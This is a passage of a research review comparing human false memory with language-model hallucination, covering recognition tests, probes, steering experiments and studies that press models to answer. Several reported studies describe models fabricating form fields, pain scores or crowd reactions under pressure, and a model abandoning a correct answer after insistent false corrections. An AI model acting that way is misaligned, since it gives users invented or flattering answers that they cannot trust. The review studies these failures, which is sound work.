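The studies' measurements differ less than their conclusions. GPT-4.1 accepted about one lure in nine, a rate much closer to that of the large open models than to that of people. Cao and colleagues call this human-like because GPT-4.1 accepted lures about twice as often as other unseen words. They are right to compare the two rates, since a model may simply accept words of any kind too readily. Qwen2 7B accepted almost a third of the lures but just as large a share of the control words, so its errors had nothing to do with the theme of the lists. However, there were only eight lures, so GPT-4.1 could produce the whole effect by accepting a single one in almost every run.

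The results for the small Llama models also differ, with 6.8% of lures accepted in one study and none in the other. Chance could explain this, because Cao and colleagues ran the open models only once per condition. A model that accepts each lure with a probability of 6.8%, independently of the rest, will reject all eight in 57% of runs. The studies also used slightly different versions of Llama.

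Relying on a single prompt is another weakness. De Langis and colleagues looked at cases where Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B differed by at least ten points under one wording. In 16% of them, the other model led by at least as much under a different wording. That figure covers all five of their psychological tests, and the DRM lists were among the tests less sensitive to wording. Together, the two studies suggest that false recognition of lures occurs in some small models, is rare in large ones, and may occur at a low rate in GPT-4.1.

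A system that compares only meanings comes much closer to the human rate. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) used an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The study encoded 24 DRM lists and counted a word as remembered if its similarity to the studied words reached 0.82, a threshold that excluded all unrelated words. The lure passed for 58% of the lists. The lure "sleep", for example, is close in meaning to the studied words "bed", "tired" and "dream", so its numbers are similar to theirs.

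The close match with the human figure depends on the threshold, but the lures passed more often than unrelated words over a wide range of thresholds. Ray Barman and colleagues infer that human and artificial memory share geometric constraints. It is safer to conclude only that judging by similarity of meaning produces this error and that checking the exact words can prevent it. A chat model with the list in its context can make that check, but search software that finds stored notes by their meaning may not, unless its developers add one.

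### More facts, more confusion

The fan effect is interference between facts instead of words. In John Anderson's original 1974 experiment, people learned facts such as "The doctor is in the park". The more facts they had learned about the doctor or the park (the fan), the more slowly they answered. A model's response time doesn't measure the same thing, so researchers use its accuracy or the probabilities it assigns to its answers.

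Cao and colleagues first gave GPT-4.1 lists of 32 such facts. When each person and place appeared in two facts instead of one, accuracy fell from 99% to 92%. They then used invented names for objects and places, with a fan of up to 20. Half of the questions were about studied facts, and the other half recombined them. A similar question for a person who had read that the doctor is in the park and the nurse is in the bank would be whether the doctor is in the bank.

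GPT-4.1 recognised 97% of the studied facts at a fan of 1 and 99% at a fan of 20, but the share of recombined facts that it wrongly accepted rose from 17% to 53%. Its error rate on recombined facts also rose as the conversation got longer, from 13% early in the test to 65% at the end. Conversation length doesn't explain the fan effect, because the researchers mixed questions with different fans in random order.

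These errors are conflations within the context. Each fact appeared only once, so no fact was more popular than another. The model still confused them, and more often when they had more parts in common. Conflation therefore doesn't require one fact to be more popular than another, at least when the facts are in the context.

The experiment also tests a theory of the human effect. In ACT-R, a model of human memory that Anderson developed, the strength of the link from a cue such as "doctor" to a studied fact is

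*S* − ln(fan)

where *S* is the maximum strength. With 20 facts instead of one, the link is weaker by ln 20, or about 3. Cao and colleagues measured the evidence in GPT-4.1 as

*a* = log [*P*(old) / *P*(new)]

which is positive when the model favours "old", meaning that it had seen the fact. If the model worked like ACT-R, *a* should fall for studied facts. Instead it rose from 6.6 to 8.3, while for recombined facts it rose from −4.7 to about 0. This fits another family of theories better, in which a fact feels familiar if its parts match many studied facts. The human data are mixed. In two older studies people accepted more recombined facts as the fan rose, but only in one of them did they also recognise fewer studied facts.

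In an earlier experiment, reported in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) put a list of about half the birds from a larger set in the models' context and asked whether a particular bird was on it. Two models, Mistral and SOLAR, were less sure that a missing bird was absent if it was a typical one, such as a robin. Nothing in the list explained this difference, so it must have come from what the models had learned about birds in training. The effect disappeared when the bird was on the list.

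Roberts and colleagues compare this to looking for a card in a deck. Someone who finds the card is certain that it's there, but someone who doesn't find it may have overlooked it, and a common card is easier to overlook than an odd one. The researchers found a similar pattern when they varied how many facts in the list concerned the same person. Four other models, including Llama 3, showed no significant effect with the birds. The effect was also on probabilities, so it may cause few errors. Still, the results show that knowledge in the weights can influence a model's judgement about what is in the context.

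### False memories in agents

*Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (Tran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "false memory" for a different problem. An agent, a program in which a model carries out tasks over many steps, may store records of past tasks and consult them later. The paper calls a memory false when the agent applies it in a setting where it no longer holds. For example, driving experience from the United States could mislead a self-driving system in Britain.

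In one of their tests, the memory consisted of six film reviews, and every positive one carried the tag "[!]". The researchers then showed the model a negative review with the same tag and counted it as a false memory if the model called the review positive. But the stored reviews were accurate, and the model didn't recall anything that hadn't happened. In Reason's terms this is closer to a rule-based mistake, because the model applied a rule that didn't fit the new review. Tran and colleagues found that, on school mathematics problems, storing more examples made this kind of mistake worse, because the model relied more heavily on the misleading pattern.

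The model's confidence in its answers was a poor predictor of these errors. Measuring how its internal activations shifted when the question changed worked better. Given one case of false memory and one sound case, this measure identified the false memory 76% to 97% of the time, depending on the type of error. The method requires access to the model's activations, and these tests used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

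### One task for people and models

Researchers designed most of these tests for people and later adapted them to models. In *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation*, Šardi and Repovš (2025) propose a single task designed for both. It would give ambiguous or misleading cues about things people know from long-term memory, so that they have to check what comes to mind. The researchers plan to measure people's accuracy and response times and to give models matching prompts. They expect models to confabulate more when the prompt is vague, but have so far published only the plan.

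Long-term knowledge is a better counterpart to a model's weights than a list someone has just read. However, Šardi and Repovš define confabulation in people as false content experienced as a memory, and in models as a coherent but inaccurate reply given without enough training data or understanding of the context. The definition for models includes a cause that the one for people doesn't, so people and models could get similar scores on the task for making different errors.

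### Similar errors and different causes

Cao and colleagues accept that similar behaviour doesn't imply a shared mechanism, and point out that theories with incompatible assumptions can predict the same memory effects. The differences between people and models are often more informative than the similarities. People recall the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, while GPT-4.1 recognised every word of a 12-word list, regardless of position. Doing arithmetic problems between study and test didn't reduce its recognition of studied words. People can typically repeat about seven digits, but the models that De Langis and colleagues tested could repeat 50 almost perfectly.

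In a delayed test, people have to rely on memory once the list is gone, while a model can still read it. A model's error therefore need not come from forgetting, even if a person's similar error does, and the remedies differ too. Garrison and colleagues found that people were better at judging the sources of words they had said aloud when learning them. For a model, quoting the relevant part of the conversation before answering may be enough, though the reality monitoring study didn't test this.

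For the same reason, good results with lists in the context don't show that a model will keep similar facts apart in its weights. A fairer comparison would be to train a model on the lists and test it without them in the context. Davidson and colleagues' retraining experiment comes closer, since their models accepted both the old and the new answer when neither was in the context.

Source monitoring research adds a kind of error that the other evidence misses, in which the model mistakes where a statement came from. Tests of stored knowledge measure only whether the model has a fact, and training experiments show only how one fact can displace another. A wrong guess becomes part of the context as soon as the model writes it. If the model later mistakes the guess for something the user supplied, it may treat its own fabrication as evidence. A false answer that it gave under pressure from the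 user could persist in the same way. Supplying the missing fact at the start might prevent the guess, but it wouldn't teach the model to tell its own statements from the user's.

Researchers could test whether a model can tell if its answer came from a document or from its weights. They would train it on one set of invented facts, put a second set in a document and include a third in both. They would then ask the model for each fact and its source, first with the document and again without it. If the model still named the document as the source of a fact it could only have learned in training, it would have made a source error despite giving the right answer.

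Developers may not need to rely on the model to identify who wrote a statement in a conversation, since a program could look this up and show the model the answer.

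## Evidence from inside the model

A program can look up who wrote a statement in a conversation, but there is no record of where a model got an answer it draws from its weights. If the model is open, researchers can alter its computation and see how that affects the answer. "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace and "Portland" as Brenda Johnston's sound equally plausible. If the model computes them differently, that difference might distinguish conflation from fabrication when the text alone can't.

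### Hiding the name

Cheang and colleagues looked for such a difference by giving 12,293 factual prompts to two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. The prompts asked for someone's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, and the Obama and Chicago example is only their illustration.

After each model had answered, the researchers blocked the last position in the prompt from attending to the person's name. They measured how much the next-token probabilities changed using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and largest when no token is possible under both. If a model outputs "Chicago" because of Obama, hiding his name should make "Chicago" much less likely. If it outputs "Portland" only because the sentence needs a city, hiding Brenda Johnston's name should change little.

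Cheang and colleagues used the average shift for correct answers as their threshold. They call every wrong answer a hallucination, associated if its shift is above the threshold and unassociated if not. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so only 16% of its errors were associated. For Mistral, the figure was 14%.

The two labels match conflation and fabrication only roughly, because a large shift shows that the answer depended on the name but not how. Many people share their father's surname, so a model with no information about Brenda Johnston might name her father as Robert Johnston. That would be a fabrication that depended heavily on her name. If this happened often, associated errors should be at least as common for obscure people as for famous ones. But they made up 1% of LLaMA's answers about the people with the fewest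 Wikipedia page views and 14% of its answers about those with the most. Unassociated errors fell from 94% to 34% between the same groups, so they were still more than twice as common as associated errors for the most popular people.

### Where the labels are circular

Cheang and colleagues found that associated errors relied on the same three steps of recall as correct answers. This result was inevitable for the second step, attention from the name, because they had sorted the errors by how much they depended on that attention. They acknowledge this and point to two other interventions, corrupting the vectors at the name and at the last position. Both also affected associated errors strongly and unassociated errors much less.

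These checks help, but they aren't fully independent. All three interventions act on the same path, and corrupting the information carried from the name, before or after it moves, will usually change an answer that relies on it. Measurements taken without intervening in the model are more convincing. In LLaMA's middle layers, the vectors at the name were about 5% shorter for unassociated errors than for correct answers, while those for associated errors were about the same length. The vectors at the last position also varied less from one person to another in unassociated errors, as we would expect if the answer depended more on the prompt's wording than on the person. Page views, which rise with associated errors, come from outside the model.

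The threshold is an average, so some correct answers must fall below it. Cheang and colleagues would have called those answers "unassociated" if they had been wrong, so the label doesn't mean that the name had no influence. The threshold also selects the errors that depend most on the name, so associated errors resemble correct answers from the start.

### What truthfulness probes detect

The two kinds of error differ in practice only if someone can detect them. Cheang and colleagues trained probes on LLaMA's internal activations and tried two simpler signals. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

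| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vector at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Vector at the last position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The model assigned its associated errors as much probability as its correct answers, so the probability of an answer was useless for finding these errors. Checking whether the model gave consistent answers when asked five times didn't help much either, scoring 0.62 for associated errors compared with 0.84 for unassociated ones.

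Earlier probes often looked better because researchers tested them on all errors together. Orgad and colleagues, for example, improved detection by reading the activations at the words that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, this gave an AUROC of 0.85 for a Mistral model, up from 0.71 when they read the activations at the end of the reply. But a detector can score well overall and still do only modestly better than chance (0.5) on some of the most misleading errors. If 84% of errors are unassociated, a detector that scores 0.93 on those and 0.69 on the rest will score 0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69 = 0.89 overall.

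Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, and contain little information about whether the answer is true. Their results support the first claim better than the second. The best probe scored 0.69 on associated errors, which is weak but clearly above chance. Orgad and colleagues also found that probes can distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Familiarity with the subject can't explain that, because the subject is the same each time. The activations may also reflect how well a particular answer fits what the model has stored about the subject, which would usually correlate with whether the answer is true.

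Neither result is a general lie detector. Orgad and colleagues' probes generalized only between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. On other tasks they were no better than the model's own output probabilities. Within a single task, however, probes could predict the pattern of errors over repeated attempts, such as the same wrong answer every time or many different ones. Knowing the pattern is more useful for choosing a repair than a truthfulness score alone.

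The same overlap limited refusal tuning. After training on unassociated errors, LLaMA declined to answer 82% of new questions of that kind. It also declined 28% of the questions on which it had made associated errors, about the same as the rate for questions it had answered correctly (29.5%). Training on associated errors instead raised refusals of questions of that kind only to 33%. Cheang and colleagues explain that unassociated errors share an internal pattern that a model can learn to recognise, whereas each associated error looks like a memory of the particular person.

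### Recognising a name

LLaMA and Mistral had no post-training here, so there was little reason to expect them to decline. An assistant that declines to answer about Brenda Johnston but not about Barack Obama must have some internal signal that distinguishes the two. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to find a candidate for this signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each internal vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries, called features, often correspond to something a person can name.

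They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. One feature was active on names like "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". To test what the features did, the researchers steered the model, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction *d* to the vector *x* at the name and the tokens that close the user's message:

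*x*ₙₑ𝓌 = *x* + α*d*

With the unknown-name feature activated, Gemma 2 2B declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also declined to answer about a famous basketball player. With the known-name feature activated, it invented an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had declined to discuss without the feature, but its overall refusals fell only slightly.

Steering with the unknown-name feature also reduced attention to the name in the parts of the model that carry facts to the last position. A model that fails to recognise a name might therefore fail to retrieve facts it has stored about it. The same signal would then contribute to both abstention and retrieval failures.

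Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. They built a more readable stand-in for the model, used it to map how features affect each other, and checked the map by changing features in the model itself. When Haiku continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When it responded as an assistant, it apologised and said it could find no record of him.

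According to their map, Haiku declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks the assistant a question, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. Michael Jordan's name activates these suppressing features, so the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features for Michael Batkin, Haiku named seemingly random sports, including chess.

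A partly familiar name can suppress the model's default of declining to answer, even when the model lacks the fact. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. It declined to answer when they asked about a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on their team. Several known-answer features were weakly active in the Karpathy case, and when the team suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer that question too.

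The Karpathy error had two causes. Haiku answered at all because it recognized his name, and it chose that paper because it associated him with deep learning. The answer is a conflation, since the paper is by other researchers in his field. Better knowledge of his publications could have prevented the error, but so could better abstention. A classification that gives each error a single cause would miss one of these ways to prevent it.

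Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. Activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan. They also had to push features far beyond their ordinary strength to get interesting effects.

### The feeling of knowing

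People also judge whether they know something before they have retrieved it. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the psychologist Asher Koriat's account of this judgment. According to Koriat, people cannot directly check whether an answer is in memory, so they infer it from what comes to mind. The more that comes to mind, and the more strongly, the surer they feel. Someone who remembers a lot about Karpathy's career might be confident that they can name one of his papers, and then name one he didn't write.

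The models' judgements also seem to be inferences. Fu and colleagues asked seven open models whether they could answer each question, then compared this with whether they did. Training the models on new facts raised their accuracy in every case but made their judgements worse in six of the seven. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B rose from 39% to 51%, while the AUROC of its judgements fell from 0.74 to 0.52, close to guessing. If a model could read off what its weights contain, its judgements should have kept up with the new facts. (It's also possible that the training simply damaged the ability to judge.)

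The resemblance to people has limits. In Koriat's account, more information makes people feel surer that they know. When Qwen2.5-7B worked on mathematics problems, writing out more of a solution also made it more certain, but some judgements moved towards "yes" and others towards "no". Fu and colleagues do not claim that models have feelings or that the mechanism is human.

Familiarity can mislead, because knowing of someone doesn't mean knowing a given fact about them. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested this on a Polish language model. Internal signals separated well-known from little-known real names almost perfectly, with scores of 0.97 to 1.00, but the model's familiarity with athletes did not match the reliability of its answers about them. Two sizes of Google's newer Gemma 4 showed the same pattern.

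### Does the model use the signal?

Later studies have mostly confirmed that models recognise names, but have had trouble showing that the recognition features control what models do. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) used Gemma 2 2B's activations to separate real places and things from invented ones, such as the country of Norlandia, with an AUROC of 1.00. But steering along the direction that separated them made the model invent more. The directions that detected invented names were almost at right angles to the one that produced refusals. Galeone and colleagues found a similar angle in four models, though they accept that the angle doesn't predict whether steering will work. Steering worked better when they turned one detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. The model then declined 73% of questions with obviously invented names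 and 60% of those with plausible ones, while refusing 1.8% of questions about real things.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined Ferrando and colleagues' own features and reproduced the main effect. Strong steering with the unknown-name feature raised abstention on unknown names from 33% to 79%. But steering this strong pushes the feature well past any value it takes in ordinary text. When Che and Li set it near the top of its natural range instead, abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

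They then paired questions about known and unknown names and copied the feature's value from one to the other. Giving a known name the value from an unknown one reproduced 12% of the normal difference in abstention, and the reverse swap removed 7%, but neither effect was distinguishable from zero. A separate direction for refusing instructions, also set to a natural value, raised refusals by 29 points, so the method can detect an effect when there is one.

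A broader signal did more. Che and Li took the average difference between the model's vectors for known and unknown names and repeated the swaps:

| Model | Difference in abstention reproduced by copying the signal in | Difference removed by taking it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |

In Llama, the signal is nearly enough to cause abstention, but abstention hardly depends on it, perhaps because other components carry the same information. Abstention depends more on the signal in Gemma, but the signal isn't enough to cause it alone. These results are consistent with recognition influencing abstention, but they rule out a single feature that works as an on-off switch in Gemma.

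Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* found a similar problem in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. A recognition feature had an AUROC of 0.81, but steering with it didn't improve the model's choice of when to decline. Switching off 200 features at once raised wrong answers about known names from 62% to 77% and reduced correct ones from 8% to zero. Because so few answers were correct to begin with, the model may not have known many of these names. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder report in *Where Confabulation Lives* that they could change a model's behaviour by steering along directions linked to confabulation, which they define as inventing facts about unknown entities. But Che and Li's results show that successful steering doesn't establish that a model uses the same direction without steering.

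Recognition also can't be the whole explanation, since models invent answers to some questions about unknown names more readily than to others. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four assistants about made-up subjects, with 15 types of question, such as which instrument someone plays. For some types, one formula roughly converts the model's vector for any subject into its vector for the answer:

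answer ≈ *W* × subject + *b*

The matrix *W* and the offset *b* are the same for every subject, so the formula yields some instrument even for a musician who doesn't exist. The models invented an answer instead of declining more often on types of question that such a formula fitted better, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. This is a plausible mechanism for fabrication, but the correlations come from only 15 types of question, which may differ in other ways, such as how many common answers they have.

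### Missing, or hard to recall?

In these experiments, errors about rare subjects seem to come from missing knowledge. Nearly all of LLaMA's answers about the least-viewed people were unassociated errors, and *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models behave much the same way with rare concepts as with nonexistent ones. Yet Calderon and colleagues' behavioural tests showed that Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of facts about rare subjects but often failed to recall them.

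Model size explains part of this. In the same tests, small models had stored far fewer facts than large ones, so LLaMA-3-8B probably lacks many that a frontier model has. The facts also differ, because Calderon and colleagues took theirs from Wikipedia articles, whereas the name of a little-known person's mother may appear in a database and hardly anywhere else.

The definitions may matter as much as the size. An unassociated error shows that the name had little influence on the model's answer to one prompt, but the weights may still contain information about the person. If the name fails to activate a stored fact in the early layers, attention has little to carry, and the error will look unassociated. Ferrando and colleagues' "unknown" names are ambiguous in the same way, because a name counts as unknown if the model answered wrongly about it. Calderon and colleagues' priming tasks made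 it easier to detect a fact that a model had stored.

One of Che and Li's experiments shows that such hidden facts exist even in a model with 2 billion weights. They asked Gemma 2 about the same things under a common name and a rare one, for example the genre of "Battlefield Play4Free" and of "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. When they copied the model's internal vector for the common name into the prompt with the rare one, accuracy rose by 10.6 points, almost the whole difference. The facts were in the weights, but the model didn't retrieve them when given the rare name. Copying only the known-name feature made no difference, so recognising the name was not enough. The retrieval may have failed because Gemma never learned that the two names refer to the same thing.

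Associated errors may also change with model size. They became more common with fame in LLaMA, but Hu and colleagues found that frontier models confused scientists less often when at least one of the pair was very famous. For GPT-5.2 with high thinking, the error rate fell from 10.9% to 5.1%. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to associations between a person and a particular award, institution or field. Small models may have learned enough about famous people to form misleading associations, while larger ones more often have also learned the fact that corrects them. But the tasks were different, and Hu and colleagues couldn't look inside the commercial models.

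An open model of intermediate size, such as Gemma 3 27B, would allow a direct comparison. In the behavioural tests, it lacked many facts and couldn't recall many others that it had stored. Researchers could block attention to the name for each of its errors and check whether the unassociated errors involved missing facts or stored ones. If many involved stored facts, a developer could use a probe for unassociated errors to detect that recall had failed, but not to determine whether the model needed to learn the fact or only needed a better cue.

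## Experiments that press a model to answer

The unfinished sentence "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" pushes a model towards naming a city, whether or not it has stored her birthplace. Psychologists have been putting people in a similar position since 1998. *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023) describes the first such experiment, in which Ackil and Zaragoza showed children and students nine minutes of a film and then interviewed them about it, including about details that weren't in the film. One group had to answer every question and guess when in doubt, while a control group answered only when certain. Later, both groups had to say whether they remembered seeing a detail in the film or only discussing it in the interview. Some of the people who had to guess remembered seeing things they had made up.

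Psychologists call this the forced confabulation effect. "Confabulation" means something different in medicine. Here, people usually know they are making something up when they first say it, and it becomes a false memory only later. One explanation, from the source monitoring framework, is that inventing a detail often involves picturing it, and people may later mistake the picture for something they saw.

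### Witnesses who had to guess

An interviewer can strengthen the effect by agreeing with an invented answer. In two experiments that Zaragoza and colleagues reported in *Interviewing Witnesses* (2001), the interviewer confirmed some invented answers as correct and responded to others with a neutral "O.K." A week later, people had false memories of things they had knowingly invented. Confirmation made these memories more common, and it made people more confident in them and more likely to bring them up unprompted one to two months later.

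People can also come to remember whole events this way. In a 2008 experiment that Riesthuis and colleagues review, volunteers saw a camp counsellor lose her balance and fall. An interviewer falsely told them that a prank had caused the fall and made them describe the prank. Among people who had been warned that some questions had no answer, the interview had no reliable effect on memory after one week but did after eight weeks, even though some of them had rejected the prank at the one-week test.

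Riesthuis and colleagues combined 12 studies with 1,387 participants. Forced confabulation raised the number of invented details people later reported by an average of 0.61 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person from the forced group has a two in three chance of reporting more invented details than one from the control group. But results differed so much between studies that a new study could plausibly find no effect or the opposite effect.

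Much of the difference comes from the choice of control group. The effect was 0.87 against ordinary controls and −0.36 against people who were free to say "I don't know" but invented an answer anyway, so voluntary inventions stuck better than forced ones. The second comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers left out everyone who declined to answer, and those who remained may have believed their answers from the start. It also complicates the finding that studies comparing separate groups of people showed no reliable effect, because half of the 18 results from those studies used voluntary inventors as the control group, which would lower the average.

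Part of the effect may come from what the questions suggest, not from having to answer them. "What logo was on the suspect's shirt?" implies that there was a logo. In two studies, people who had not been forced to guess still gave more answers to unanswerable questions they had heard before than to new ones.

### A form with no room for "I don't know"

Many companies use language models inside other software, which needs answers in named fields that a program can read. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested whether such forms make models invent things. The inputs were 40 social media posts with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. Thirteen models had to describe the reaction in three formats:

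1. A few sentences of prose.
2. A form in which the model could mark any field as having insufficient evidence or leave it empty.
3. A form that required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote.

The post and the question stayed the same. Usman counted any specific claim about what people were saying or feeling as an invention, since the model had seen none of the replies. The table gives the percentage of trials with an invention:

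| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form with required fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Seven other open models | 82–100 | 98–100 | 100 |

When answering in prose, GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 trials. When filling in a form with required fields, it invented one every time, for example reporting that opinion was "mixed" and listing three themes. For this model, the lack of an opt-out explains the inventions better than the form's suggestion that the replies had themes, which is similar to the suggestion in the logo question. The form with an opt-out made the same suggestion, and GPT-5.5 used the opt-out every time.

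The other models fit this pattern less well. Most of the open ones invented a reaction in nearly every prose answer, so a form could hardly make them worse. Letting them decline to answer didn't help much either. Usman repeated the test on five of them, using software that restricted their output to tokens that fitted the form, including the "insufficient evidence" option. In 40 trials each, they never declined to give the sentiment, the themes or the quote. Two of them declined to say how controversial the post was, 12 times in all. Usman infers that the models avoid the option wherever it would leave a question unanswered. But nine of the 12 cases came from one model, so they aren't much evidence of a general pattern.

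Requiring fields had opposite effects on Haiku and GPT-5.5. Haiku's inventions fell from 55% in prose to zero, because it ignored the form in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it couldn't fill it in. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. This is honest, but a program expecting a completed form would treat it as a crash. Usman concludes that resistance depends on training, not size. Among the Claude models, Sonnet invented far more than Haiku or Opus, which counts against a simple effect of size, but we can't tell from these results what in the training made the difference.

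With the required form, telling the models not to infer sentiment made no difference for four of the six Usman tried, including GPT-5.5. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, went from inventing an answer every time to leaving every field empty. Usman ran only ten trials per model.

A second test used 20 customer support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 chose a customer sentiment from a fixed list all 20 times. It made up entries in the required list of complaints three times. The form also required a quote from the customer, and the model always wrote that none was available. It could write this in a free-text field, but the list of sentiments had no "unknown" option.

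Some of these sentiments had a little evidence behind them. One ticket showed high priority and three earlier contacts, and GPT-5.5 called the customer "frustrated". The field displays this guess as a fact, but the guess is reasonable, so it is a less clear case of fabrication than the three themes the model gave for replies it had never seen.

The three Claude models invented nothing about the customers in any format, although Sonnet had invented a reaction to the social media posts in at least 90% of trials. Usman suggests that attributing made-up statements to one person may trigger safety training that summarising a crowd doesn't. When the tickets did include a transcript, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly.

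### A pain score from a sentence about a canoe

An impatient user can press a model to answer, as a required field can. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (De and Pavuluri, 2026) used recordings of 51 people reading standard sentences aloud, such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks", with one hand in cold or warm water. Seven models read a transcript and had to rate the speaker's pain from 1 to 10 or abstain.

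De and Pavuluri first checked that the transcripts were uninformative about pain. They trained the same simple classifier to detect pain from the sound of the voice and from the words. The AUROC was 0.62 for the sound and 0.49, no better than guessing, for the words. A more powerful classifier might find more, but the participants read fixed sentences in random order, so there is little reason to expect the words to contain information about pain. Any pain score that a model confidently gives from a transcript is therefore a fabrication.

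With a neutral prompt, nearly all the models declined nearly every time. The researchers then added pressure. In one version, a doctor needed a rating immediately and refusing was "not an option". In another, the user said the speaker sounded like about an 8 out of 10 and asked for the model's own number. Each version had three wordings. The reply form always let the model abstain, so here the pressure came only from the words. The table counts an invention as confident if the model rated its own confidence at 0.7 or more:

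| Model | Declined, neutral prompt | Declined, urgent doctor (range over wordings) | Confident invention, urgent doctor | Confident invention, user suggests 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 72% (29–100) | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97% (92–100) | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 96% (90–100) | 0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 57% (18–100) | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 59% (14–92) | 15% | 42% |
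| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 37% (29–45) | 53% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 15% (0–45) | 76% | 99% |

GPT-5.2 declined 18% of the time with one version of the urgent request and 100% of the time with another, so a test with a single prompt could have led to very different conclusions depending on its wording.

When GPT-5.2 did answer, its average confidence was only 0.27, and in a related test it gave a pain score of 1 every time. An answer with such low stated confidence isn't a hallucination in the strict sense. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, however, often gave a number with high confidence. In one case, a model given the transcript "10 inches" reported a pain level of 10 with a confidence of 1.0. These confidence ratings are self-reported and may not match the probabilities the models computed.

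### No inventions in 5,760 answers

Models can also be very reliable at not inventing missing information. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, generated an encyclopedia of 8,780 imaginary solar systems, guilds and creatures, and gave five models excerpts of about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Some questions asked for a fact about one of these things that the text never stated. In 5,760 answers to such questions, no model invented the fact. The models also rarely accepted a false premise, such as a wrong diameter for a star, doing so in at most 5 of 60 answers for any combination of model, format and length.

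A model that declined every question would also get a perfect score for not inventing facts, as Eliav acknowledges. Refusals did become common with very long excerpts. Haiku 4.5, for instance, declined 90% of the questions with a false premise at 128,000 tokens, but none at 2,000. Up to 64,000 tokens, however, the models correctly answered at least 98% of the questions whose answers were in the text. They weren't simply refusing everything, so the result is good evidence for the shorter excerpts.

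Haiku 4.5 was used in both this test and Usman's, where it invented a reaction in 55% of its prose answers. The difference probably comes from the question. A text either gives a star's name or doesn't, but a like count seems to be evidence of the public mood, so a model can easily go from describing the post to describing the reaction. Questions that invite an inference may therefore lead a model to invent details even when nothing forces it to answer.

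### When a model accepts a false correction

In forced confabulation studies, researchers also want to know what happens to the invention afterwards. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, ask a similar question about false answers that come from the user. Their protocol, called Knowledge Answer Divergence, has three stages:

1. The model must answer a factual question correctly in two different wordings.
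2. The user contradicts it and proposes a specific wrong answer, in up to four increasingly insistent messages, the last of which appeals to authority. The conversation stops as soon as the model accepts the wrong answer.
3. The researchers save the conversation at that point and continue it in several ways, each independent of the others.

Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, passed the first stage on 313 of 1,500 questions and then accepted the false answer to 300 of them. In a later experiment with 46 such cases, the final message told the model to answer from its own knowledge and disregard earlier claims. Only the preceding conversation varied:

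| What the model could still read | Correct answers out of 46 |
| --- | --- |
| The full conversation | 16 |
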